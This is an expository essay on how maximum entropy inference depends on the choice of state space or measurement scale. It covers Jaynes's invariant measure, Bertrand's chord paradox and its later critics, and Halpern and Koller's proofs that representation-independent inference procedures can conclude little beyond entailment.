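# Representation Dependence in Maximum Entropy Inference and Halpern and Koller's Impossibility Results

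## How maximum entropy works and why the list of outcomes matters

Maximum entropy inference is a rule for choosing a probability distribution when many distributions fit the available information. It picks the most spread-out of these. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed the rule in 1957, using a measure of spread that Claude Shannon had introduced in information theory in 1948, and physicists, engineers and statisticians soon adopted the rule. Jaynes argued that the chosen distribution is "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information", a phrase that *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?* (Williamson, 2023) quotes at the start of its survey of the field.

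The rule's answers depend on how one lists the possible outcomes, a well-known weakness called representation dependence. Two people with the same information can arrive at different probabilities for the same event because one of them drew finer distinctions. In *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* (2004), the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Daphne Koller proved that other inference rules share this weakness, and that any rule without it must lack other properties that people want from inference.

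A few terms are needed throughout. A *state space* is the list of mutually exclusive outcomes over which one assigns probabilities. If one describes a situation with yes-or-no propositions, each state is one way of making them true or false, so three logically unconnected propositions give eight states. A *representation* is a choice of state space or, for a continuous variable such as length, a choice of scale. A *refinement* is a change of representation that splits at least one outcome into several. The *knowledge base* is the set of constraints on probabilities that one takes as known, or equivalently the set of distributions that satisfy them. For a distribution $p$ over $n$ states, the *entropy* is

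$$H(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log p_i .$$

It is zero when one state has probability 1, and it reaches its maximum, $\log n$, when every state has probability $1/n$. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. The maximum entropy rule is to take, from all the distributions in the knowledge base, the one with the highest entropy. (Sometimes there is none. If all one knows about two states is that the first has probability strictly below 1/2, one can always raise the entropy by moving a little closer to 1/2.)

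Williamson gives an example in which an experiment has four possible outcomes and we know only that outcome 1 has probability 0.1. The other three must share the remaining 0.9, and maximum entropy divides it equally, 0.3 each. The entropy of that distribution is about 1.90 bits. A distribution with 0.7 on outcome 2 and 0.1 on each of the others would also fit what we know, but its entropy is only about 1.36 bits.

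### The uniform distribution inside the formula

Entropy looks like a property of one distribution on its own. In fact the formula hides a comparison with another. *Relative entropy*, also known as KL divergence, measures how far a distribution $p$ departs from a distribution $q$:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{i} p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i} .$$

It is never negative, and it is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are the same. Now let $q$ be the uniform distribution $u$, which puts $1/n$ on each of the $n$ states. Then

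$$D(p\,\|\,u) = \sum_i p_i \log (n p_i) = \log n + \sum_i p_i \log p_i = \log n - H(p),$$

and so $H(p) = \log n - D(p\,\|\,u)$. In the example above, 1.90 bits is the full 2 bits minus a departure of about 0.10. Since $\log n$ is a constant, the distribution with the highest entropy is simply the one in the knowledge base that lies closest to uniform. The equivalence also runs the other way, as *The Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy* (2023) notes: if one minimizes relative entropy from a prior distribution and makes that prior uniform, the maximum entropy rule comes back.

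So the rule starts from the uniform distribution and moves only as far as the constraints force it to. But a distribution is uniform only over a particular list of states, and a refinement changes the list. Suppose a refinement splits state $i$ into $m_i$ finer states, $N$ in all, while the knowledge base still constrains only the old states. Whatever probability $p_i$ an old state has, the entropy is highest when its parts share that probability equally. The entropy of the refined distribution is then

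$$H(p) + \sum_i p_i \log m_i = \log N - D(p\,\|\,w), \qquad w_i = \frac{m_i}{N} .$$

The rule therefore selects the $p$ closest to $w$ on the finer list and the $p$ closest to $u$ on the coarser one. In $w$, a state split into three has three times the weight of a state left whole. If every state is split into the same number of parts, $w$ equals $u$ and the result does not change. The weighting of outcomes relative to which one measures entropy is called the *base measure*. Ordinary maximum entropy gives equal weight to every outcome on whatever list one supplies.

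### Counting states

When there are no constraints, or when the uniform distribution already satisfies them, the probability of an event is the fraction of states in which it holds. All the standard discrete examples can be calculated this way.

Halpern and Koller consider an object about which nothing is known and ask for the probability that it is colorful. If "colorful" is the only proposition, there are two states and maximum entropy gives 1/2. Suppose the vocabulary instead has "red", "blue" and "green", and "colorful" means that at least one of the three is true. Then there are eight states, only one of them has no color, and the answer is 7/8. Some of those eight states describe an object that has more than one color. Ruling them out leaves four states (red, blue, green and colorless), and the answer becomes 3/4. The change from 7/8 to 3/4 reflects the information that no object has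 two colors, but the difference between 1/2 and 3/4 comes only from having names for three colors. In every version, the knowledge base implies only that the probability is between 0 and 1.

Their other example includes a constraint, that half of birds fly. The propositions "bird" and "fly" give four states, two of them with a bird, and the bird flies in exactly one of those two. The uniform distribution therefore satisfies the constraint, and the probability that a given thing is a bird is 1/2. One could instead use the terms "bird" and "flying bird", adding that every flying bird is a bird. That leaves three states: a flying bird, a bird that does not fly, and something that is not a bird. The uniform distribution again satisfies the constraint, but the probability of a bird is now 2/3. The difference comes entirely from the things that are not birds, to which the constraint does not apply.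 They take up two states in the first vocabulary, because "fly" divides them into fliers and non-fliers, but only one in the second.

Adding information does not always remove the dependence on the list of outcomes. Jaeger's *Measure Selection* (1998) gives an example in which we know that the probability of life on Mars is at most 0.9. If the only proposition is "there is life on Mars", maximum entropy gives it a probability of 0.5. If the propositions are "there is plant life" and "there is animal life", three of the four possible states contain life, and the answer is 0.75. The bound changes neither answer because both are already below 0.9. A tighter bound would narrow the gap. With a bound of 0.6, the answers are 0.5 and 0.6, and with a bound of 0.4 or below, they are the same. Constraints remove the dependence on the list only where they are strong enough to override the uniform distribution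 on both lists.

### What does not change the answer

Maximum entropy is less sensitive to representation than these cases may suggest. Renaming the states has no effect, since the formula contains only their probabilities. Adding propositions that the knowledge base never mentions also has no effect on the probabilities of the original propositions, a property called language invariance. For example, if "heavy" is added to a vocabulary that has only "colorful", each state splits into exactly two, and by the formula for refinements, the probability of "colorful" stays at 1/2.

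Learning about an unrelated property also leaves the probability of "colorful" unchanged. Suppose one learns that the object is heavy with probability 0.9. The entropy of a joint distribution is at most the sum of the entropies of its parts, and it equals that sum only when the parts are independent. Maximizing entropy therefore makes "heavy" and "colorful" independent and maximizes the entropy of each separately, so "colorful" stays at 1/2. Halpern and Koller credit the logician Jeff Paris with proving these invariances in a 1994 book.

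This protection depends on the new propositions being unconnected to the old ones. If we keep "colorful", add "red", "blue" and "green", and define "colorful" as "red, blue or green", eight of the sixteen truth assignments are consistent with the definition. The object is colorful in seven of those eight, so the probability of "colorful" rises to 7/8, even though the definition gives no new facts about whether the object is colorful.

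The center-of-mass rule lacks even the weaker protection. It averages all the distributions in the knowledge base, counting each one equally, and Jaeger thinks it is closer to how people actually reason. If told that a biased coin lands heads with probability between 0.6 and 0.9, most people would guess the middle, 0.75, which is also the center of mass. Maximum entropy gives 0.6, the permitted value nearest to one half. However, Jaeger calls it "quite disturbing" that the center of mass moves when the vocabulary also contains the proposition that the coin is a quarter, about which one knows nothing. The average falls from 0.75 to about 0.73 because, with four states instead of two, there are more ways to build a distribution whose probability of heads is near one half than one whose probability is near 0.9. Masterton had proposed, on other grounds, a rival to Williamson's version of maximum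 entropy, and Landes and Masterton found in *Invariant Equivocation* (2016) that this rival is equivalent to the center-of-mass rule.

### Is the choice of language itself information?

Paris and Alena Vencovská showed in 1990 that maximum entropy is the only rule that satisfies a short set of common-sense principles, and in 1997 they defended it against the charge of representation dependence. According to Jaeger, they argued that it is not a flaw for "life" and "plant or animal life" to lead to different numbers, because the choice of description is itself relevant information.

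In *What You See Is What You Get* (2014), Paris responds to an example by the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld. If the states are the six faces of an ordinary die, maximum entropy gives a probability of 1/6 for throwing a 1. Seidenfeld instead classifies each throw by the number on top and whether that number is less than, equal to or greater than the sum of the visible side faces. Only fourteen combinations are possible, and only one has a 1 on top, so maximum entropy gives 1/14. Paris replies that the list of fourteen leaves out most of what everyone knows about dice, and that critics compute an answer from this list and then use the missing knowledge to make the answer look silly. To show that the finer list is not absurd in itself, he imagines a solid with fourteen numbered faces, for which 1/14 is the sensible probability of face 1. Lumping the other thirteen faces into five groups leaves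 six alternatives and gives face 1 a probability of 1/6, and now the coarse list looks foolish. The stated constraints are the same for the die and the solid, but the unstated background knowledge is different.

This is convincing for the die, where the missing knowledge is easy to name (the cube is symmetric), but much less convincing for Mars. Paris asks that the knowledge base contain everything the reasoner knows, and a reasoner who knows what "life" means knows that plants and animals are kinds of it. Once that is in the knowledge base with a proposition for each kind, the answer is 0.75. With three kinds it is 0.875, and with four or more it equals the 0.9 bound. But learning words for kinds of life should not change the probability of life on Mars. For the die, Paris's remedy is to add matching distinctions for every reordering of the faces, which restores the symmetry and the answer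 of 1/6. The same remedy for Mars would be to split "no life" as finely as "life", and it is hard to say what the pieces would be. Paris concedes that writing down everything one knows is a serious difficulty for everyday use of the rule.

Halpern and Koller accept part of the defense. They agree that a choice of representation can encode the bias of whoever designed the knowledge base, and note that machine learning researchers have long regarded some such bias as unavoidable in learning from evidence. But they also describe a case that counts against the defense. One agent has a temperature sensor and a motion sensor, another has a color sensor and a distance sensor, and it seems fair for them to describe the world in different vocabularies. Both can express the distance to a certain tree, but neither has observed anything yet. If the vocabulary carries information, perhaps they should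 disagree about that distance, and each should change its mind if they swap sensors, still without observing anything. Halpern and Koller find this unreasonable.

In this example, an extra temperature reading does not change the probabilities maximum entropy assigns to distance, because maximum entropy is language invariant. The agents disagree only if their vocabularies divide distance itself differently. An agent whose states are "near" and "far" gives "near" a probability of 1/2, while one that also distinguishes "near enough to touch" from the rest of "near" gives it 2/3. This is an ordinary difference between instruments, so the example still holds. Halpern and Koller take an intermediate position, that an inference rule should agree across representations that are reasonable for the problem at hand, such as "colorful" and "red or blue or green", but need not agree across a translation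 that turns "red" into "sparrow".

Williamson, writing nearly two decades later, sides with Paris and Vencovská and argues that a language might contain information because languages evolve to represent the world and reason about it efficiently. The distinctions in a language are therefore implicit evidence about which distinctions matter, and Williamson regards dependence on them as "relatively unproblematic". This argument applies better to a natural language with a long history than to a list of variables drawn up for one problem or the factory settings of a sensor. It also does not resolve the color example, because English speakers have long found "colorful", "red", "blue" and "green" all useful.

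Other recent work looks for the right list outside language. *Against Self-Location* (2024), which is mainly about how confident one should be about one's own place in the world, sets a stricter condition for ordinary outcomes: the correct way to divide them up is an empirical matter that depends on the physical process producing them, and nobody can know it in advance. For the die this agrees with Paris, because throwing a cube is a process that treats six faces alike. For Mars it means that neither 0.5 nor 0.75 is justified until one knows something about how life begins. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) considers the principle of indifference, the older idea that equal ignorance calls for equal probabilities. It argues that one can state the principle rigorously within inductive logic, but not from Kolmogorov's axioms, the standard foundation of probability theory, alone. Those axioms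 do not determine which list of outcomes one should be indifferent over.

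## Continuous variables and Jaynes's limiting density of discrete points

A length or a volume can take infinitely many values, so there is no list of states to count. One describes such a quantity with a probability density $p(x)$, and the probability that $x$ lies in an interval is the area under $p$ over that interval. The obvious way to extend entropy to this case is to replace the sum with an integral:

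$$h(X) = -\int p(x)\log p(x)\,dx .$$

This is the *differential entropy*, which Shannon included in his 1948 paper. Unlike the entropy of a list, it can be negative, and its value depends on the scale of measurement.

Suppose one measures $y = g(x)$ instead of $x$, where $g$ always rises or always falls. A short interval of width $dx$ becomes one of width $|g'(x)|\,dx$ and contains the same probability, so the density of $y$ is $p(x)/|g'(x)|$. Putting this into the definition gives

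$$h(Y) = -\int p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{|g'(x)|}\,dx = h(X) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log|g'(X)|\big].$$

Changing units from meters to millimeters adds $\log 1000$ to the differential entropy of every distribution, so their ranking by entropy stays the same. If the change of variables $g$ is not a straight line, the added term depends on the distribution, so the ranking can change.

Suppose we know only that a cube's side $L$ is between 1 and 2 centimeters, so its volume $V = L^3$ is between 1 and 8 cubic centimeters. The probability that the side is at most 1.5 centimeters is 0.5 if $L$ is uniform, but $2.375/7$, or about 0.339, if $V$ is uniform, because a side of 1.5 gives a volume of 3.375. The differential entropies, in nats (using natural logarithms), are as follows.

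| Distribution | Entropy measured in $L$ | Entropy measured in $V$ | Chance that $L \le 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L$ uniform | 0 | 1.87 | 0.5 |
| $V$ uniform | −0.07 | 1.95 | 0.339 |

Someone who measures sides will therefore choose the distribution that is uniform in $L$, and someone who measures volumes will choose the one that is uniform in $V$. Here $g'(L) = 3L^2$. The average of $\log 3L^2$ is 1.87 when $L$ is uniform, but 2.02 when $V$ is uniform, because a uniform volume makes large cubes more likely. That difference is large enough to change which distribution has the higher entropy.

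### The limit of a list of points

In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes (1968) argued that the integral is the wrong formula. He wrote that it "is not the result of any derivation", since Shannon's theorem identifying entropy as the measure of information holds only for discrete distributions. Jaynes instead started from a discrete set of points and took a limit, an argument he had first published in 1963.

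Place $N$ points along the axis and let $N$ grow. Suppose that the fraction of the points lying between any two values $a$ and $b$ tends to $\int_a^b m(x)\,dx$. The function $m$ is the *limiting density of discrete points*. Near the point $x_i$, neighboring points are about $1/(N m(x_i))$ apart. Each point therefore represents a stretch of that width, and its probability is

$$p_i \approx \frac{p(x_i)}{N\,m(x_i)} .$$

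Put this into the ordinary entropy formula:

$$-\sum_i p_i\log p_i \;\approx\; \log N - \sum_i p_i\log\frac{p(x_i)}{m(x_i)} \;\approx\; \log N - \int p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{m(x)}\,dx .$$

This is $\log N$ minus a relative entropy, like the formula for refinements of a discrete list. The list has many points where $m$ is large, just as a state had a large weight when it was split into many parts.

The term $\log N$ grows without limit, because picking out one point takes more and more information as the list gets finer. For any given $N$, however, it is the same for every distribution, so it has no influence on which one comes out highest. Jaynes dropped it and kept

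$$H_c = -\int p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{m(x)}\,dx .$$

A change of variable divides both $p$ and $m$ by $|g'|$, so their ratio stays the same. The probability $p(x)\,dx$ in each small interval also stays the same, so $H_c$ does not change. If $m$ is uniform in $L$, the uniform-side distribution has $H_c = 0$ and the uniform-volume distribution has $H_c \approx -0.07$. If $m$ is uniform in $V$, the uniform-volume distribution has $H_c = 0$ and the uniform-side distribution has $H_c \approx -0.07$. These values are the same whether one measures sides or volumes.

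Now suppose we know the averages $F_k$ of some functions $f_k(x)$. Adding a small change $\delta p$ to the distribution alters $H_c$ by $-\int \delta p\,(\log(p/m)+1)\,dx$. At the maximum this must be zero for every change that keeps the total probability at 1 and leaves the known averages alone. That happens when $\log(p/m)$ is a constant plus a weighted sum of the $f_k$, which gives

$$p(x) = \frac{m(x)}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_k \lambda_k f_k(x)\Big).$$

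The constant $Z$ makes the total probability 1, and the known averages determine the weights $\lambda_k$.

If we learn that the average side of such cubes is 1.6, the solution is $m(L)$ times $e^{\lambda L}$. The probability that a side is at most 1.5 is 0.351 if $m$ is uniform in $L$ and 0.350 if it is uniform in $V$. Without the average, the probabilities were 0.5 and 0.339, so here a single constraint removes nearly all of the disagreement.

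With no constraints, the exponential disappears and the answer is $m$ itself. Jaynes recognized the problem, noting that $m$ is, up to a constant factor, the distribution that describes "complete ignorance" of $x$, which is what people had wanted maximum entropy to supply. The corrected formula gives the same answer on every scale once the user has chosen $m$, but choosing between $m$ uniform in $L$ and $m$ uniform in $V$ is the original problem again.

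### Choosing the measure by symmetry

In 1968 Jaynes proposed deriving $m$ from the transformations that leave a problem essentially the same. He started from the principle that two problems with the same prior information should, for consistency, get the same prior probabilities. If we know nothing about an object's size, changing the unit of length gives a new problem about which we know exactly as much as before, so the density must have the same form in both units.

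For the side of a cube, let the new unit turn $L$ into $aL$. The probability in a small interval must not change, so $f(L)\,dL = f(aL)\,d(aL)$, or

$$f(L) = a\,f(aL) \quad\text{for every } a>0 .$$

Setting $L = 1$ gives $f(a) = f(1)/a$, so $m(L)$ is proportional to $1/L$. For sides between 1 and 2, the probability that the side is at most 1.5 is then $\ln 1.5/\ln 2 = 0.585$. Volume is also a quantity of unknown scale, so the same argument gives a measure proportional to $1/V$. For volumes between 1 and 8, the probability that the volume is at most $1.5^3 = 3.375$ is $\ln 3.375/\ln 8$, which is also 0.585. Jaynes's own example was the rate of a random process, timed by two observers whose watches run at different speeds. For a position with no known origin, the corresponding transformation is a shift, and the measure is uniform.

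The statistician Harold Jeffreys had already recommended $1/x$ for any positive quantity, because the rule gives the same result for $x$ as for its powers. Jaynes thought the rule applied to quantities of unknown scale, not to every positive quantity. One can relabel the positions on an infinite line with positive numbers so that using $1/x$ for the labels contradicts the uniform measure for the positions.

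A less obvious case is the unknown success rate $\theta$ of a repeated trial. Jaynes imagined a population whose members have heard such conflicting things that one more piece of evidence changes each person's opinion but leaves the overall distribution of opinions unchanged. This condition leads to a measure proportional to $1/(\theta(1-\theta))$. After $r$ successes in $n$ trials, the estimate of $\theta$ is $r/n$, provided there has been at least one success and one failure, while the uniform prior of Bayes and Laplace gives $(r+1)/(n+2)$. Jaynes considered the uniform prior right for someone who already knows that both success and failure are possible, and his own measure right for someone who does not know this.

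The integral of the measure $1/L$ over all positive lengths is infinite, so it is not a probability distribution. Restricting it to lengths from 1 to 2 makes the integral finite but breaks the scale symmetry used to derive the measure, since doubling the scale would turn that range into 2 to 4. The figure of 0.585 therefore comes from deriving a measure for all positive lengths and then restricting it to a range that lacks the same symmetry.

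Jaynes replied that complete ignorance is an idealization, since no real problem stays the same from the scale of an atom to that of a galaxy, but that the form of the measure still holds over the range where we are ignorant. His second reply was to treat the measure as an input to maximum entropy and the bounds as information added later. This is reasonable for someone who had no idea how big the cube was before learning the bounds. But if a saw cuts the sides and can stop anywhere between two marks on a rail, the side is a position on the rail, the relevant transformation is a shift, and the answer is 0.5 again.

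### Bertrand's chord problem

Jaynes tested the method on a problem that the mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle. If the circle has radius 1, the chord is longer than the side when its distance $r$ from the center is less than 1/2. Bertrand gave three answers, each time assuming that a different quantity was uniformly distributed.

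| Uniform quantity | Density of $r$ | Chance of a long chord |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the center | $1$ | 1/2 |
| Endpoints on the circumference | $2/(\pi\sqrt{1-r^2})$ | 1/3 |
| Midpoint over the area of the circle | $2r$ | 1/4 |

Churchill and Williams (2026), in *A Discretization of Bertrand's Paradox*, used finite sets of equally likely chords and still obtained 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 as limits, so infinity does not cause the trouble. In Jaynes's terms, their lists of chords have different limiting densities.

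Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, pictured the chord as a long straw tossed onto a circle on the floor. Bertrand's question does not specify which way the observer faces, how large the circle is or exactly where it lies. Jaynes argued that if the question has a definite answer, that answer cannot depend on any of these. He looked for the density $f(r,\theta)$, per unit area, of the chord's midpoint at distance $r$ and direction $\theta$ from the center.

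Rotating the observer shows that $f$ depends only on $r$. For size, Jaynes compared the circle of radius $R$ with a smaller one inside it that has the same center. A straw that crosses the small circle also crosses the large one, with the same midpoint, and the two problems must have solutions of the same form. Only the densities

$$f(r) = \frac{q\,r^{q-2}}{2\pi R^q}, \qquad q>0,$$

satisfy this condition. The chance of a long chord is then $(1/2)^q$. The answer 1/2 corresponds to $q=1$ and 1/4 to $q=2$, while the density that gives 1/3 does not have this form and drops out.

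Finally, Jaynes moved the circle a distance $b$. A straw whose midpoint was at distance $r$ from the old center now has its midpoint at distance $|r - b\cos\theta|$ from the new one. The same set of straws must have the same probability for both circles, so $r^{q-1}$ must equal $|r-b\cos\theta|^{q-1}$ for every displacement. This is possible only if $q=1$, which gives the answer 1/2.

Jaynes also expected this result in practice, because any other distribution of chords would have to differ from one circle to the next, and a person who cannot reliably hit a particular circle could hardly produce such differences on purpose. He and Charles Tyler tossed broom straws onto a five-inch circle, and the chord lengths from 128 successful tosses fitted the prediction closely.

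### Objections and replies

Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, derived all three of Bertrand's answers from the same three symmetries. For 1/4, he imagined throwing a dart with a straw attached and turning the straw until the dart is at the midpoint of the chord. If the circle moves, the dart stays where it is and the chord changes, so the density per unit area must be constant, which means $q=2$. For 1/3, an experimenter spins a needle at the center, walks to the circumference in the direction it points, and spins again to choose the chord. The direction the experimenter faces is arbitrary at each spin, so all pairs of angles are equally likely.

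Drory tried another version of the 1/3 method by standing a pointed stick on the circumference and letting it fall. In 700 attempts it fell across the circle 363 times, and 123 of those chords were long, about 34 percent, which is close to 1/3 and far from 1/2. He concluded that Jaynes's experiment does not confirm an independent analysis, because the equations already describe the tossing of straws. In his view, the symmetries help to find the distribution once one has chosen a procedure, but they do not determine which procedure to choose.

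Drory is right about Bertrand's question as worded, because "a chord at random" does not rule out his alternatives. In these, the experimenter uses the circle to place the line, so a line placed for one circle does not also serve for another. What remains of Jaynes's result is substantial, because it covers every case in which lines fall without regard to the circle. Jaynes did say that he was interpreting the question, remarking that "presumably, we do no violence to the problem" by thinking of straws.

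In *Bertrand's Paradox and the principle of indifference*, Shackel distinguished two ways of attacking the paradox, splitting the question into several clear ones or showing that it was already clear, and argued that neither had succeeded. A later theorem, in *The Principles of Probability*, shows that the principle of indifference requires only that the distribution of chords be the same in every direction, and so is consistent with any answer from 0 to 1. Gyenis and Rédei (2015), in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, interpreted the paradox as a proof that uniform probabilities need not stay uniform when the outcomes are relabeled.

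Shackel and Rowbottom (2019), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, pointed out that Jaynes's 1973 solution never calculates an entropy, and they tried the calculation with differential entropy. Chords have no measure of their own, so the calculation has to use the measure of another space whose points are matched to chords. Some of the resulting distributions have infinite entropy, so many tie for the maximum. If all of these had to agree on the probability of a long chord (one longer than the side of the inscribed equilateral triangle), exchanging the roles of long and short chords would force that probability to be 1/2. But the same exchange would give probability 1/2 to chords shorter than half the side, and another 1/2 to those between half the side and the full side. Short chords would then have a total probability of 1, which contradicts the probability of 1/2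 for long chords.

Unlimited entropies are a problem for differential entropy without a fixed base measure. Once a normalized base measure $m$ is fixed, Jaynes's corrected formula has a maximum of zero, reached only when the distribution equals $m$. Shackel and Rowbottom reply that relative entropy requires a prior and that there is none for chords, which again raises the question of where $m$ comes from. Chechile, in *Bertrand's Paradox Resolution and Its Implications for the Bing–Fisher Problem*, proposes a resolution that applies maximum entropy to one primary variable, with added constraints, but choosing that variable is itself a choice of $m$.

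In the latest exchange, Diederik Aerts and Massimiliano Sassoli de Bianchi (2014) split Bertrand's paradox into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is to say what one throws (a stick, two pebbles, or a single pebble). The hard one is to say what "at random" means when nobody knows how the throwing is done, and they addressed it by averaging over all possible ways of throwing. Shackel (2024), in *Bertrand's paradox and the principle of indifference*, a book with the same title as his earlier article, objected that such an average needs a weighting of the ways of throwing, and that different weightings give different answers.

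Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*, replied that every weighting with a certain symmetry gives the same average. When the range of possible positions is divided into equal cells, the weighting must stay the same however the cells are rearranged. Every cell then has the same average probability, so the average over all ways of throwing is uniform. For a stick, this gives 1/2.

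He also conceded Shackel's main mathematical point and proved a version of it. Calling cells "equal" already requires a way of measuring size, and no probability distribution stays the same under both rearranging cells and stretching them. Invariance under rearrangement forces the distribution to be uniform, but a stretch that squeezes half of the range into a quarter of it puts half of the probability in that quarter, where a uniform distribution has only a quarter. Indifference therefore can't provide a measure of size, which has to come from a physical model of what is being thrown. For straight lines in a plane, only one measure, up to a constant factor, is unchanged by shifts and rotations, and it gives Jaynes's 1/2. Sassoli de Bianchi considers it largely a matter of taste whether one calls the paradox solved or Bertrand's question incomplete.

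Some problems have no such model. In a puzzle by Richard von Mises, a mixture of water and wine is at least half wine, and the question is how probable it is that the mixture is at least three-quarters wine. The answer is 1/2 if the fraction of wine is uniform and 1/3 if the ratio of water to wine is uniform. Jaynes admitted in 1973 that he did not see how to apply his method here, and suggested that the problem leaves so much unspecified that no solution could have all the required symmetries. Parker and Jeynes, in *A Maximum Entropy Resolution to the Wine/Water Paradox*, propose a solution that adds an assumption from outside the puzzle, Benford's law, which describes a regularity in the first digits of many collections of numbers. A density proportional to $1/x$ produces the same regularity, so this assumption is close to the scale measure that Jaynes had used elsewhere.

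## What Halpern and Koller proved

Maximum entropy needs a list of outcomes or a measure $m$ from its user. In 1961 the philosopher Wesley Salmon made it a formal requirement that a rule of inference not need such a choice, and he called this the criterion of linguistic invariance. Halpern and Koller consider it essentially equivalent to their own notion of representation independence. Salmon wanted to use the criterion to defend a particular method of inductive inference, but Barker pointed out in a published commentary that the method did not satisfy it. Salmon proposed a modified method in 1963, but Halpern and Koller's theorems imply that it is not representation independent in their sense.

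Paris's 1994 book covers rules that always select a single distribution. His *atomicity* principle requires a rule's answers to stay the same when one replaces a proposition with a formula in a new vocabulary, as when "life" becomes "plant life or animal life". Paris proved that no single-valued rule satisfies atomicity.

For example, suppose an inference rule, given no information, assigns "colorful" the probability $a$. Replacing "colorful" with "red" must not change the probability, so "red" also gets $a$, and so do "blue" and "green". If the states are red, blue, green and colorless, then "red, blue or green" has probability $3a$. But "red, blue or green" can also replace "colorful", so its probability must be $a$, which means $a = 0$. Replacing "colorful" with "not red" then gives "not red" probability 0, so "red" must have probability 1, which contradicts $a = 0$.

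Halpern and Koller considered a wider class of rules, which can assign an event a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Ranges are harder to contradict, because several events can all have probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9.

### Procedures and translations

An *inference procedure* takes a consistent knowledge base, selects a non-empty subset of the distributions it allows, and concludes whatever holds in all the selected distributions. *Entailment*, the most cautious procedure, selects every allowed distribution and so concludes only what follows logically. Maximum entropy usually selects just one. A procedure may be undefined for some knowledge bases, as maximum entropy sometimes is.

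The proofs rely on two consequences of this definition. If a procedure infers two statements separately, it also infers their conjunction, and no procedure infers a contradiction from a consistent knowledge base.

To compare answers across state spaces, one needs a way to translate events. An *embedding* $f$ assigns to each event in the old space an event in the new one, and preserves "or" and "not":

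$$f(S\cup T) = f(S)\cup f(T), \qquad f(\overline{S}) = \overline{f(S)} .$$

An embedding $f$ is *faithful* if $S$ implies $T$ exactly when $f(S)$ implies $f(T)$. Translating both "warm" and "sunny" as "pleasant" is not faithful, because it adds the information that "warm but not sunny" is impossible. On a finite list of states, a faithful embedding turns each old state into one or more new states, and every new state comes from exactly one old state, so the embedding is either a refinement or a renaming.

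An embedding translates a knowledge base by replacing each event in it with the corresponding event in the other representation. If "colorful" has probability 0.7, the translation requires only that the probabilities of red, blue and green add up to 0.7, which many distributions satisfy. Halpern and Koller proved that an embedding is faithful exactly when it preserves all entailments between knowledge bases and conclusions.

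A procedure is *representation independent* if it gives the same conclusions before and after every faithful embedding. This definition applies directly to the color example. It also applies to the bird example once we exclude the impossible state of a flying bird that is not a bird, which has no counterpart in the vocabulary of "bird" and "fly".

Entailment is representation independent, but it lets us conclude very little. Halpern and Koller therefore asked how much more a representation-independent procedure can conclude. They call a procedure *essentially entailment* for a knowledge base if the knowledge base entails $a \le \Pr(S) \le b$ whenever the procedure concludes $a < \Pr(S) < b$. Such a procedure may exclude the endpoints of the entailed range, but it cannot narrow the range further.

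### When the knowledge base contains only certainties

The first result about representation independence (Theorem 4.11) is that every representation-independent procedure is essentially entailment for knowledge bases that are empty or contain only the information that some event is certain.

Suppose a representation-independent procedure infers from an empty knowledge base that the probability of "colorful" is above 0.3. Take a new space with the four states red, blue, green and colorless. One faithful embedding translates "colorful" as "red" and "not colorful" as "not red". Three others translate "colorful" as "blue", "green" and "colorless", respectively. An empty knowledge base stays empty under each translation, so the procedure must infer that each of the four states has a probability above 0.3. The total would be above 1.2, which is impossible.

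Any lower bound above zero leads to the same contradiction, though a smaller bound may require more states. For a bound of 0.01, 101 states are enough. An upper bound below 1 fails too, because it gives "not colorful" a lower bound above zero.

The argument also works when something is known for certain, such as that the object is a toy. Four embeddings can all leave "toy" unchanged but translate "colorful toy" differently, as "red toy", "blue toy", "green toy" or "colorless toy". The knowledge base is then the same under all four, and no two of the translated events can occur together. In general, the proof requires translations that agree on the knowledge base but translate the event in question into mutually exclusive events.

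Given only that some statement is certain, a representation-independent procedure can therefore draw only three kinds of conclusion about the range of an event's probability. If the statement implies the event, the probability is 1. If the statement rules the event out, the probability is 0. Otherwise, the procedure can infer at most that the probability is strictly between 0 and 1. With no information, maximum entropy assigns a probability of 1/2 to each of two possible outcomes, so it cannot be representation independent.

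Knowledge bases of this kind can include statistics. In a language that can express counts of objects, "90 percent of birds fly" is a statement about how many birds there are and how many of them fly, and we can know it for certain. If we also know that a particular animal is a bird, these two facts don't settle whether it flies, so a representation-independent procedure cannot conclude that it probably does.

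### Assuming independence by default

That theorem does not cover knowledge bases that contain probabilities, and Halpern and Koller proved a different result for them. People often assume that two variables are independent when nothing connects them. *Minimal default independence* is a weak form of this assumption. If the knowledge base constrains only the first of two variables, the procedure must conclude that $\Pr(S \text{ and } T) = \Pr(S)\Pr(T)$ for every event $S$ about the first and every event $T$ about the second. Maximum entropy satisfies this condition, but Theorem 4.16 shows that no representation-independent procedure can if it accepts knowledge bases stating that a probability lies within a given range.

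The proof uses two yes-or-no variables. Suppose they are whether some past day was wet and whether a letter arrived on it. We know that the probability $p$ of "wet" is between 1/3 and 2/3, and we know nothing about the probability $q$ of a letter. Say that the variables agree if the day was wet with a letter or dry without one. If they are independent, the probability that they agree is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) .$$

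This is an average of $p$ and $1-p$ with weights $q$ and $1-q$. Both $p$ and $1-p$ are at least 1/3, so the average is at least 1/3 whatever $q$ is. Entailment gives no such bound, because without independence the variables could differ with probability 1.

Now translate into a space of eight states that records whether the day was wet and which of the four seasons it fell in.

| Original state | Translation |
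|---|---|
| Wet, letter | Wet day in spring |
| Wet, no letter | Wet day in another season |
| Dry, no letter | Dry day in spring |
| Dry, letter | Dry day in another season |

This embedding is faithful. It translates "wet" as "wet", so the knowledge base does not change, and it translates "the variables agree" as "the day was in spring". The procedure must therefore give spring a probability of at least 1/3. Similar embeddings require the same for summer, autumn and winter, so the four probabilities would add up to at least 4/3, which is impossible.

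Halpern and Koller conclude that a procedure that treats learning a fact as conditioning on it cannot both ignore irrelevant information and be representation independent. For such a procedure, ignoring an unrelated fact means giving an event the same probability with or without the fact, which makes the two independent.

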